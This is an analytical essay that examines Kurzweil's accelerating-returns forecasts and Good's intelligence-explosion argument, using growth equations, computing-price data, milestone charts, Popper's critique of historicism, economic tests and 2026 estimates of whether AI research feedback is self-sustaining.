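Some critics object that nothing can grow to infinity. Whether that touches Kurzweil depends on what kind of growth he means. In exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows at a rate proportional to its size:

dx/dt = ax

The solution is x = x₀·exp(at), where x₀ is the starting value. However large *a* is, x is finite at every date.

Now suppose that growth responds a little more strongly to size:

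dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

In this equation *e* is any number above zero. Collecting the terms in *x* on one side and integrating gives

x^(−e) = x₀^(−e) − a·e·t

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

T = 1/(a·e·x₀^e)

At that moment *x* is infinite. With a = 0.02, e = 1 and x₀ = 1, T is 50 years. The table compares the two kinds of growth from the same start.

| Years | dx/dt = 0.02x | dx/dt = 0.02x² |
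|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite |

The exponential quantity doubles every 35 years forever. The other quantity, which follows a hyperbola, doubles in 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. These intervals add up to T = 50 years, when the quantity becomes infinite. T is very sensitive to *e*. If *e* is 0.1 instead of 1, T is 500 years.

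Kurzweil claims only finite growth. In 2001 he wrote that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and in 2006 he explained that his metaphor was the horizon around a black hole, not the infinite point at its centre. A double exponential is also finite at every date, so the objection about infinity does not apply to his claim. But since he agrees with Kelly that no point on an exponential curve is special, the date 2045 has to come from his separate estimate of computing power.

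Kurzweil's figures can easily be misread as implying that progress will become infinite. *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of the historian Michael Bess's books, discusses Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century's achievements amount to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, that the next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, the one after that seven, "and so on". If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite by 2028. But if the rate doubles every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The second interval is roughly half the first, as Kurzweil said, but the later ones shrink more slowly and their sum has no limit.

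A more serious weakness lies in what Kurzweil assumes about *e*. He wrote his argument out as equations. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, which together give dW/dt = aW, the exponential case. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential. (The formula he printed for this second case actually reduces to exp(ct²), which grows more slowly, but his assumptions do lead where he says they lead.)

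Exponential growth here depends on new knowledge arriving in proportion to computing power. If each advance makes the next one harder, *e* is below zero. With e = −0.5 and the same starting values, *x* reaches 36 after 500 years, compared with about 22,000 under exponential growth. Feedback alone therefore doesn't guarantee exponential growth.

There is some evidence that advances do get harder. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a 2020 study by four economists which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. A steady exponential trend is still possible as long as firms keep spending more on research. But the trend would then depend on growing investment, which makes it more fragile than Kurzweil's picture of technology building on itself.

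### What the price of computing shows

The best statistical test of Kurzweil's curves partly supported him. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures: storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, and the cost of each. Five of the six series began in the nineteenth century. The team kept only record-setting performances, so that missing data on mediocre machines would not affect the results, and allowed for the way one year's departure from a trend tends to carry over into the next.

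Doubling times had shrunk in all six cases, so simple exponential growth could be rejected. Three faster curves fitted the past almost equally well: a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date; Kurzweil's double exponential, which never reaches infinity; and two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. Kurzweil's curve fitted slightly worse than the other two. The three curves gave very different predictions, and the hyperbolas' dates for infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful.

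The joined exponentials describe progress without a law of acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Nagy and colleagues cite, found a major break in the speed of computers around the Second World War. Perhaps progress sped up when engineers replaced slow mechanical parts with fast electronic ones, then continued at the new rate. If so, a smooth curve drawn through machines from both sides of the break would show a growth rate that keeps rising, even though it rose only once.

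Later data can help to decide between these curves. Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains a formula fitted to the twentieth century, in which the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year *y* is 10 raised to the power

6 × 3.4^((y−1900)/100) − 11

This gives about 10^16 for 2023, in line with the essay's forecast that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain that year. It also implies that the computing power a dollar buys should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports an actual gain of about 11,200-fold since 2005.

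That improvement amounts to a doubling every 16 months or so, but it is a twentieth of what the formula implies. It is also slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001, when he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a Substack essay, compares levels instead of gains and puts the shortfall in 2023 at about a hundredfold on Kurzweil's own data. The double exponential has therefore failed for this period. Simple exponential growth fits much better. It appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Kurzweil's 2024 chart shows what he calls a roughly straight line on such a scale.

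Such a chart makes the failure hard to see. A logarithmic scale gives each multiplication by ten the same height, and the vertical axis of the 2024 chart covers about eighteen of them, so a twentyfold shortfall takes up only a fourteenth of the axis. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Kurzweil's trend against more sober estimates. It adds a 2023 graphics card to his old plot and reports that the trend has continued "essentially unabated". The trend would look that way by eye even if the card's price were wrong by a factor of ten.

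More recent figures show no return to acceleration. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Because this measures average spending rather than the best machine available, it does not directly continue Kurzweil's series. The growth was also uneven, with performance per dollar hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as a new generation of chips came into use. A forecast based on a single year's growth would have been far too low or far too high.

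### Why milestone charts point to the present

The price data cover little more than a century and one family of technologies. Kurzweil relies on milestones for the claim that everything has been accelerating since life began. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reproduces a list of 27 "canonical milestones" that goes back to Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. The table below shows the later part of the list, with the last two columns calculated from the dates.

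| Milestone | Years before 2020 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Democracy and the Axial Age | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Zero and the fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 63% |
| Renaissance and scientific method | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Modern physics, cars, aircraft | 100 | 50 | 50% |
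| Nuclear energy and the Cold War | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The last entry on the list, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, is five years old on this reckoning. The gaps between events shrink roughly in proportion to the events' ages. From the first stars onwards, every gap except the last is between a third and three-quarters of the age of the event that begins it.

In a simplified list of events 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 years ago, and so on, the gap from each event to the next is exactly half the event's age. If the gaps are plotted against the ages with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall on a straight line, whatever produced the pattern. History may really have sped up, but people also remember the recent past in more detail, and a list made that way would give the same line. For example, someone might include both the transistor and the structure of DNA for the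 past century but only one entry for several thousand years of farming.

The line also has to end at the chartmaker's present. As an event's age approaches zero, so does the gap between it and the next event, which implies infinitely rapid change. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines but called the milestone chart a cheat because it stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving a week apart.

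In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the milestone chart in 1800, it would have shown a Singularity in 1800. Kelly's explanation is slightly off, because he says exponential growth makes a straight line when both scales are logarithmic, but the time scale has to be linear. The milestone chart shows hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Franklin would have seen that date fall in 1800 only if his list of events had thinned out with age as ours does. This is plausible, and a historian could check it by charting the milestones in an encyclopaedia from Franklin's time. If the line pointed to about 1800, our tendency to remember recent events better would be the likelier explanation, but if it pointed to the middle of the twenty-first century, Kurzweil would have remarkable evidence.

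Kurzweil replied to both men that nobody can extend a chart of this type into the future, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches the present. He said that extending a trend requires an ordinary time scale, like the one he used to chart how long the telephone, television and mobile phone took to reach mass use. He is right, but he also told Kelly that the charts are meant only to show that paradigm shifts in biology and technology have come faster and faster. So by his own account, the milestones don't support the 2045 date. They also don't securely establish past acceleration until someone rules out the effect of memory.

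Pigliucci's complaint that the milestones are arbitrary has some basis, since the lists disagree. The canonical milestones put the domestication of fire 325,000 years ago, while the Russian physicist Alexander Panov's list, which Bellina and colleagues also use, puts the discovery of fire 600,000 to 700,000 years ago. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil tried to address this concern by plotting fifteen lists from different authors, which gave much the same line. That answers the suspicion that he picked events to suit himself, but it does not rule out the effect of memory, because all fifteen authors looked back from about the same moment.

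Pigliucci objects to the word "evolution", and Kurzweil replies that biology and technology both build new things out of the results of earlier stages. That similarity is real, but it doesn't show that both must accelerate at related rates, since mutations arise without a designer and engineers choose what to work on next. This dispute doesn't affect the evidence from the price of computing, which doesn't depend on the Cambrian explosion.

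Bellina and colleagues take the milestone lists as given and propose a cause for the pattern. New things arise by combining existing ones, and the number of possible combinations grows explosively with the number of things. When treated as a smooth process, their model produces a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Their best fit for the canonical milestones puts that date at 2058, plus or minus about 18 years. Their best fit for Panov's list puts it at 2016, which had already passed. Earlier analyses of the same two kinds of list had given 2029 and 2027. They attribute the differences partly to where each series stops.

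They illustrate the problem with an example from a 1960 article on world population. They write that Charlemagne, using data up to the year 800, would have projected a singularity 300 years ahead, while Napoleon, with later data, would have projected one just 30 years ahead. The 1960 article seems to have meant these figures as the margins by which the two emperors would have missed its own date of 2026, but on either reading the projected date depends on the last observation.

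They also argue that the infinity comes from the mathematics of smooth curves, whereas real milestones arrive one at a time. When they ran their model in steps, it put the next milestone in 2045 and the one after that around 2065, beyond the supposed singularity, with nothing infinite happening in between. Although 2045 is also Kurzweil's date for the singularity, the model doesn't predict what that milestone would be, and they regard the 2065 date as pure speculation.

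### Do S-curves add up to an exponential?

Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, became his most persistent critic. He argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit, so S-curves describe growth better than exponentials do. The growth that Kurzweil takes for an endless exponential may be the steep middle part of one very large S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

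The data cannot easily settle this, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. In the standard equation for an S-curve,

dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling on *x*. When *x* has reached 10, a ceiling of 1,000 slows growth by 1%, and a ceiling of a million slows it by 0.001%. No historical record of technology is accurate enough to reveal the difference. A forecaster who has only the early data can fit either curve, but the two forecasts will eventually differ by a factor of 1,000.

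Kurzweil's chain of S-curves does not settle the question either. Growth stays exponential only if each new method arrives on time and raises performance enough. Suppose each method improves performance a thousandfold over twenty years. If the next one arrives ten years late, or offers only a tenfold gain, growth slows, and the whole chain can flatten into an S-curve. Kurzweil's evidence that new methods arrive on time is that they have done so in computing at least four times. That makes a fifth timely replacement reasonable to expect, but four cases are too few to establish a law about every later one. He also claims that the physical limits of computing will not matter before the end of this century, which physicists can examine separately.

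Modis's own method has done no better as a general law. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of users to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini note that it is now about 92% in the United States and still rising. Modis had warned that his figure was only notional. Fisher and Severini accept that an S-curve suits a percentage, which cannot exceed 100, but they object to treating it as the natural shape of all history. Kurzweil and Modis each choose a curve first, and their forecasts follow from that choice.

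### Popper against prophecy

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked *historicism*, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. He was mainly criticizing political theories, especially Marxism, but two of his arguments apply directly to the law of accelerating returns.

One objection is that the law of accelerating returns describes a trend, and a trend is not a law because it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Popper argued that there can be no law of the overall course of evolution, only a description of it, because the evolution of life on Earth is a single historical process. He gave population growth as an example of a trend that might last for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

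Events have since borne him out on this example. In the 1960 article cited above for Charlemagne and Napoleon, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population had followed a hyperbola from the year 1 to 1958. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. It had fitted nearly two thousand years of data, but about sixty years later, in 2020, the simple version of the formula gave about 36 billion people, more than four times the actual 7.8 billion.

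In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal production, and he later extended it to human thought. According to Fisher and Severini, he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Popper did not object to trends that come with an explanation and a list of conditions. Kurzweil offers an explanation, so his law is better than a bare extrapolation. But the explanation works only if new knowledge keeps pace with computing power, investment keeps growing and a new method is ready when the old one reaches its limits. Kurzweil argues for some of these conditions, yet he treats the Singularity as destiny, as though they were bound to hold. Fisher and Severini contrast him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said that such a future was likely *if* current trends continued and superintelligence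 proved feasible. Kurzweil's claim is much closer than this conditional forecast to what Popper called prophecy, and in 2020 the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accused Kurzweil of that kind of unscientific historicism.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can scientifically predict future discoveries. Anyone who could predict a discovery this way would already have made it. Popper added that this does not rule out every social prediction, and economists may still forecast what will happen under stated conditions.

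The argument rules out forecasting the content of a discovery, but it is less clear that it rules out forecasting a rate of progress. In 2005 nobody could have described the chips of 2023 in detail, yet someone who extended the existing trend could have predicted that a dollar would buy thousands of times more computing. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing any of the inventions. Kurzweil's favourite example is the Human Genome Project. Early critics calculated from the sequencing speed of the time that the work would take thousands of years, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. To forecast that, one had to expect faster sequencing but did not need to know how the faster machines would work.

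Popper's second argument does not refute the law of accelerating returns as a claim about rates. But such forecasts still assume that discoveries nobody can yet describe will keep arriving at the usual pace, and his first argument applies to that assumption. The second argument also separates two kinds of forecast that Kurzweil treats as one. The price of computing in 2045 is a matter of rates, while what people will do with the computing, and whether they will merge with their machines, depends on what they learn in the meantime. A forecast that somebody will find the methods needed for human-level intelligence by a given year falls between the two, because it requires a particular discovery without specifying it.

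In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Mark Silcox similarly argues that the Singularity lies on the border between what Popper called technological prediction and prophecy. An engineer who explains how to build a shelter that will withstand a typhoon makes a technological prediction, which people can act on, while someone who announces that a typhoon is coming makes a prophecy, because people can only prepare for it. Silcox places the Singularity between the two because its forecasters see it both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason. He also thinks we should be even more sceptical than Popper was of our ability to imagine life among superior minds. This scepticism counts against Kurzweil's confident descriptions of life after 2045 much more than against his price charts.

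Fisher and Severini go further and conclude that the whole dispute depends on questions without scientific answers, including whether growth will be exponential. They may be right about the very long run, but people can predict how a specific technology will grow over ten or twenty years, and measurements can show the prediction to be wrong.

### A version that could fail

J. Doyne Farmer, one of the researchers who tested the computing curves, helped show how to do this. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues used prices and production figures for 62 technologies to compare six formulas for predicting costs. They used *hindcasting*, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date, then comparing it with what happened next. One of the formulas was a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by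 a constant percentage each year. It did nearly as well as the best, Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles.

Wright's law and the law based on the calendar did about equally well because production had grown exponentially. If production stopped growing, Wright's law would predict slower progress, while the calendar-based law would predict no change in pace. This is the sort of testable condition that Popper asked for.

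Farmer and François Lafond took the next step in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of a price as a random walk with a drift: each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shock has a lasting effect. In the simplest case, a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. If the shocks have a typical size of σ, the variance of the error is

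σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from misjudging the average rate, a mistake that builds up every year. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, which widens the errors. They found by hindcasting that errors across very different technologies grew roughly as their theory predicted.

Kurzweil's claim about computing could take the same form. His figure of an 11,200-fold gain over 18 years implies growth of about 68% a year. Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 0.3, so that a typical year departs from the trend by about 30%. The typical error is then a factor of about two after five years, three after ten and eight after twenty-two. For 2023 to 2045, the central forecast is a gain of about 90,000-fold, with roughly a two-thirds chance of a gain between 11,000-fold and 730,000-fold. Growth at the 49% a year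 that Epoch AI reports would produce a gain of only about 6,500-fold, which is below the central forecast but well within what chance could explain. A gain of less than a hundredfold would have a probability below one in a thousand, and most people would count it as a refutation.

A serious version would also name the measure now, such as calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar, and say which machines count and who will supply the prices. Anyone defending the wider claim about technology in general would have to choose a sample of technologies before seeing how they do, since a list chosen afterwards will favour those that improved fastest. Farmer and Lafond found that rates of improvement differ greatly between technologies, so the forecast would need a separate rate for each. If computing fell short on the chosen measure while improving on another, such as energy per calculation,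 the forecast would still count as a miss, though the forecaster could start a new one for the other measure.

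## How could an intelligence explosion be tested?

Researchers can test Kurzweil's version of the Singularity by checking a forecast of computing prices, but Good's version could be true even if that forecast failed. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. To test his argument, researchers have to find out how fast research progresses when machines do it.

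### Good's argument step by step

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes the short passage in which Good made his case. The argument has five steps:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. That machine could therefore design a better machine than people can.
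4. Each better machine could design a better one in turn.
5. The improvements would come quickly enough, and stay large enough, to leave human intelligence far behind.

Good stated the first three steps and concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His conclusion also depends on the last two steps, which he did not state.

The third step is reasonable. People designed the first machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it, if any improvement is possible. The fifth step doesn't follow from the others, as an example from Walsh shows. Suppose each generation gains only half as much intelligence as the previous one did. If the first machine has an intelligence of 1, its successors reach 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. They improve forever but never become twice as intelligent as the first machine, so the first four steps would be true without an explosion.

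"Unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, and people can measure that.

### When growth becomes explosive

Economists have a standard model of research, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same performance. Let S be the amount of research effort. In a simple form of the model, progress follows

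dA/dt = c·A^p·S^q

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent q measures how much extra effort helps. If q is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If researchers get in each other's way, q is lower. The exponent p measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is higher if they supply better tools and lower if they use up the easy ideas.

While people do the research, S depends on how many of them the laboratories hire. Now suppose that AI takes over and supplies research effort in proportion to A. Replacing S with A gives

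dA/dt = c·A^(p+q)

This is the equation behind the earlier comparison of exponential and hyperbolic growth. If p + q is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and in practice keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it. If p + q equals 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, A still rises, but its growth rate falls.

The table shows one case on each side of the line. In both, q is 0.7, and A starts at 1 and initially grows at 50% a year.

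| Years | p = 0.1, so p + q = 0.8 | p = 0.5, so p + q = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 32 |
| 8 | 19 | 3,125 |
| 9 | 25 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | infinite |

In the explosive case, a fixed number of human researchers would have raised A only twelvefold in ten years, so the explosion comes from replacing them with machines. After two years, though, the two cases differ by less than a quarter, so someone with only two years of rough measurements could not tell which case they were in.

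It is hard to measure p and q separately, but as long as p is below 1, the ratio q/(1−p) is enough, because it exceeds 1 exactly when p + q does. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. When research effort grows steadily, A ends up growing q/(1−p) times as fast as effort, so the return is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of effort. In the table, the return is 0.78 in the slow case and 1.4 in the explosive one.

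Real AI systems don't supply research effort in simple proportion to A, so it also matters how much an improvement in algorithms raises a system's capabilities and how much a gain in capabilities adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply these two quantities by the return to research. If the product exceeds 1, progress speeds up even with no growth in human staff or computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

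This also answers a point Walsh raised about measuring intelligence. Growth that is exponential on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one, so the claim that intelligence grows exponentially depends on the choice of scale. The product does not depend on that choice, because stretching the scale gives better algorithms more points but makes each point add proportionally less to research, and the two changes cancel out.

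A model can also assume the explosion from the start. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) has human engineers improve AI exponentially until it matches them, after which AI does the engineering. Using processor speed as a crude measure of intelligence, and assuming humans are a hundred times ahead, he calculates that AI would match humans in about ten years and its intelligence would become infinite about two years later. But constant human effort produces exponential growth only if p is 1, and then any positive q makes the total exceed 1, so an explosion is certain once AI contributes to the engineering. Kendiukhov presents the dates as an illustration, and acknowledges that the present growth trend can't show which equation will hold after machines take over the work.

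### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad's main objection is that defenders of the intelligence explosion have to assume very fast growth that lasts for a very long time. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it takes less than eighteen months. Thorstad thinks such growth is unlikely enough at the outset, though not physically impossible as far as he claims, that its defenders need to give strong evidence for it, which they have not done.

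He doubts it partly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish, near the surface, are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and firms kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

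These figures show that human-led research needs ever more effort, but they don't show that p + q is below 1. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. If research effort rose eighteenfold to make up for the lost productivity, it doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors, a return of about five. If transistors could do the work of chip engineers in proportion to their number, Thorstad's own example would imply an explosion.

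Transistors can't do that, and the comparison is weak evidence about AI software, where the return may be much lower. But it shows that both sides can accept that ideas get harder to find and still disagree about whether machines can supply extra research effort faster than the difficulty grows.

The most developed reply to Thorstad's objection is *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. They argue that automated research can overcome diminishing returns in two ways. Advances in one field can help research in another, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher output can also pay for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, produces a singularity within six years.

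That result counters the claim that diminishing returns *must* prevent an explosion. It is weaker evidence that one is coming, because the simulation begins with fully automated software research, which critics doubt will happen. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the result if automation of other tasks advances fast enough, but that condition also needs to be checked.

### Walsh's six arguments

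In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He rejected only the idea that runaway exponential growth in their intelligence would follow, and gave six reasons.

One possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion is diminishing returns. If a system's intelligence starts at 1 and rises first by 1/2, then by 1/4, with each gain half the size of the last, it never reaches 2. Walsh adds that even exponential improvement might not be enough if the problems to be solved get harder even faster.

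He also argues that speed is not intelligence. A dog that thought much faster would still not play chess. This is a good reply to the claim that faster chips alone will produce a superior mind, but Good's argument does not rely on speed, since his machine is a better designer by definition.

Walsh's "anthropocentric" argument is that human intelligence is one point on a range that runs from cockroaches to people and beyond, so nothing special has to happen when machines pass it. He is right, and human intelligence has no special role in the growth model either. An explosion begins when the feedback is strong enough, which could happen before machines match general human intelligence or long afterwards. Walsh allows that some other level of intelligence might be a tipping point.

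Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments rests on the difference between doing a task well and getting better at learning. Neural networks had learned to recognise speech and objects, he wrote, but people had made the improvements to the underlying learning algorithms. This was true in 2016, but AI systems now take part in that work. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents have recently beaten the best known results on some optimisation problems. They also cite tests in which models usually outperformed people who had between 8 and 40 hours to solve such problems, though the same models did poorly at complex debugging. Walsh's distinction still matters, because a system that makes existing code run faster may be unable to invent a better way of learning.

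Walsh's last two arguments are about limits. The first is that physics limits every machine, and intelligence may have its own limits, perhaps not far above the human level. The second is that some problems quickly become too hard for any computer as they grow. If a problem with *n* parts takes 2^n steps, a machine a million times faster can handle only about twenty more parts in the same time. People face these problems too, though, so a machine could far surpass us without solving them. A limit would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but it would count against Good's claim only if it were close to the human level, and Walsh gives no evidence that it is.

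### Nordhaus's tests in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an explosion in national statistics. He treats the Singularity as a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth, driven by computing. That would require firms to be able to replace people with machines across most of the economy. Cheap computing is not enough. Artificial light has also become enormously cheaper since 1800, but it hasn't come to dominate the economy.

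The forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises his six tests. "Capital" in the table means machines, buildings, software and other things people make to produce something else.

| Quantity | What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | Growth is slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising by about 0.5% a year, so roughly a century away |
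| Price of capital | Becomes very low | Falling rather slowly, except for computers |
| Capital compared with output | Rises | Falling slowly |
| Share of information technology in all capital | Becomes dominant | Rising, but more than a century away |
| Wages | Growth speeds up | Growth is slowing |

Four tests fail, and the other two put the event about a century or more away. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity is not near.

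Nordhaus's method is better than arguing over milestones, because he specifies in advance what a singularity would look like in each test and uses figures that anyone can look up. But it has two weaknesses. His estimates of a century assume that the present slow trends will continue, while the hypothesis under test predicts that they will speed up. The tests also can detect an explosion only after it reaches the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. It would begin inside a few laboratories, and Nordhaus's tests could all stay negative during it.

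The answer also depends on the period chosen. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while the growth of world output has sped up over the past 10,000. He argues that for most of history more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restart it if it did the work of people, because factories can build more computers. If Davidson is right, 150 years of steady growth are poor evidence about an economy in which machines do the research, since no such economy has existed yet.

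### Measuring the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists who work outside the AI companies, tried to measure the feedback directly. They needed estimates of all three quantities in their condition.

The calculation of the return to research uses an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year. The number of staff and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

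The economists measured capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points when its developers use 2.7 times as much computing power, and the economists assumed that better algorithms have the same effect. On that assumption, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

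Almost nobody has measured how much productivity an extra point adds, so the estimate is rough. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than a model the company released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. In a recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

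The economists concluded that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold.

Their other inputs are just as uncertain, and one of them could reverse the verdict. They also list an estimate by the researcher Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If that figure replaced the threefold one, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the engineers' 9%. Two of the nine are researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. In a note on the work, they called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR (2026)).

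Even if the product rose above 1, it might not stay there. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that step free, the total cost would fall by half but could fall no further. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". They also consider shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. Experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

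Other figures from 2026 point the same way, but most of them come from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own estimate of how much AI multiplies their productivity | About 4 at Anthropic; 1.4 to 2 among technical workers | Anthropic; METR |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | Up about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
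| How often Claude beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research | 50% for models of 2025, 64% for one in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to running coding models | Up a hundredfold in six months | OpenAI |
| Daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

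The first four rows come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the last from an OpenAI chart that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Willison guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

None of these figures measures the speed of research. Spending shows how much researchers use AI. An engineer can add eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. METR's survey comes from outside the companies, but it also relies on people's impressions, which can be wrong. A 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI tools made them less productive.

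A better test could be an experiment in which a laboratory gives its newest model to randomly chosen teams and the previous model to others, then compares their progress. This would measure how much research effort an extra point of capability adds, which is the quantity we know least about. Cunningham and colleagues also ask the companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. METR notes that the companies have already released much useful data of this kind and could release more.

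### Why fast progress is not enough

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why not every impressive new model is evidence for an intelligence explosion. He borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. His version for AI divides the boost that an improvement gives to later research by the rate at which research becomes harder. Improvements multiply from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. In the simple model with p and q, the number is q/(1−p), the return to research.

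In Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips and staff speed up progress without changing this number. A rich laboratory could therefore advance very quickly even with a number below 1. Progress at a laboratory with a number above 1 could look unremarkable at first, because each improvement has to be built into a new model before it can help with the next. If the number were 1.5 and each new generation took a year, the effect of an improvement would take at least about 1.7 years to double, however much the laboratory spent.

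Measuring one company at a time might also miss an explosion. If two laboratories each have a number of 0.7 and each gains 0.4 from the other's discoveries, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined number is 1.1. Burtsev adds that amplification can end when research becomes hard enough, so a number above 1 today would not guarantee superintelligence.

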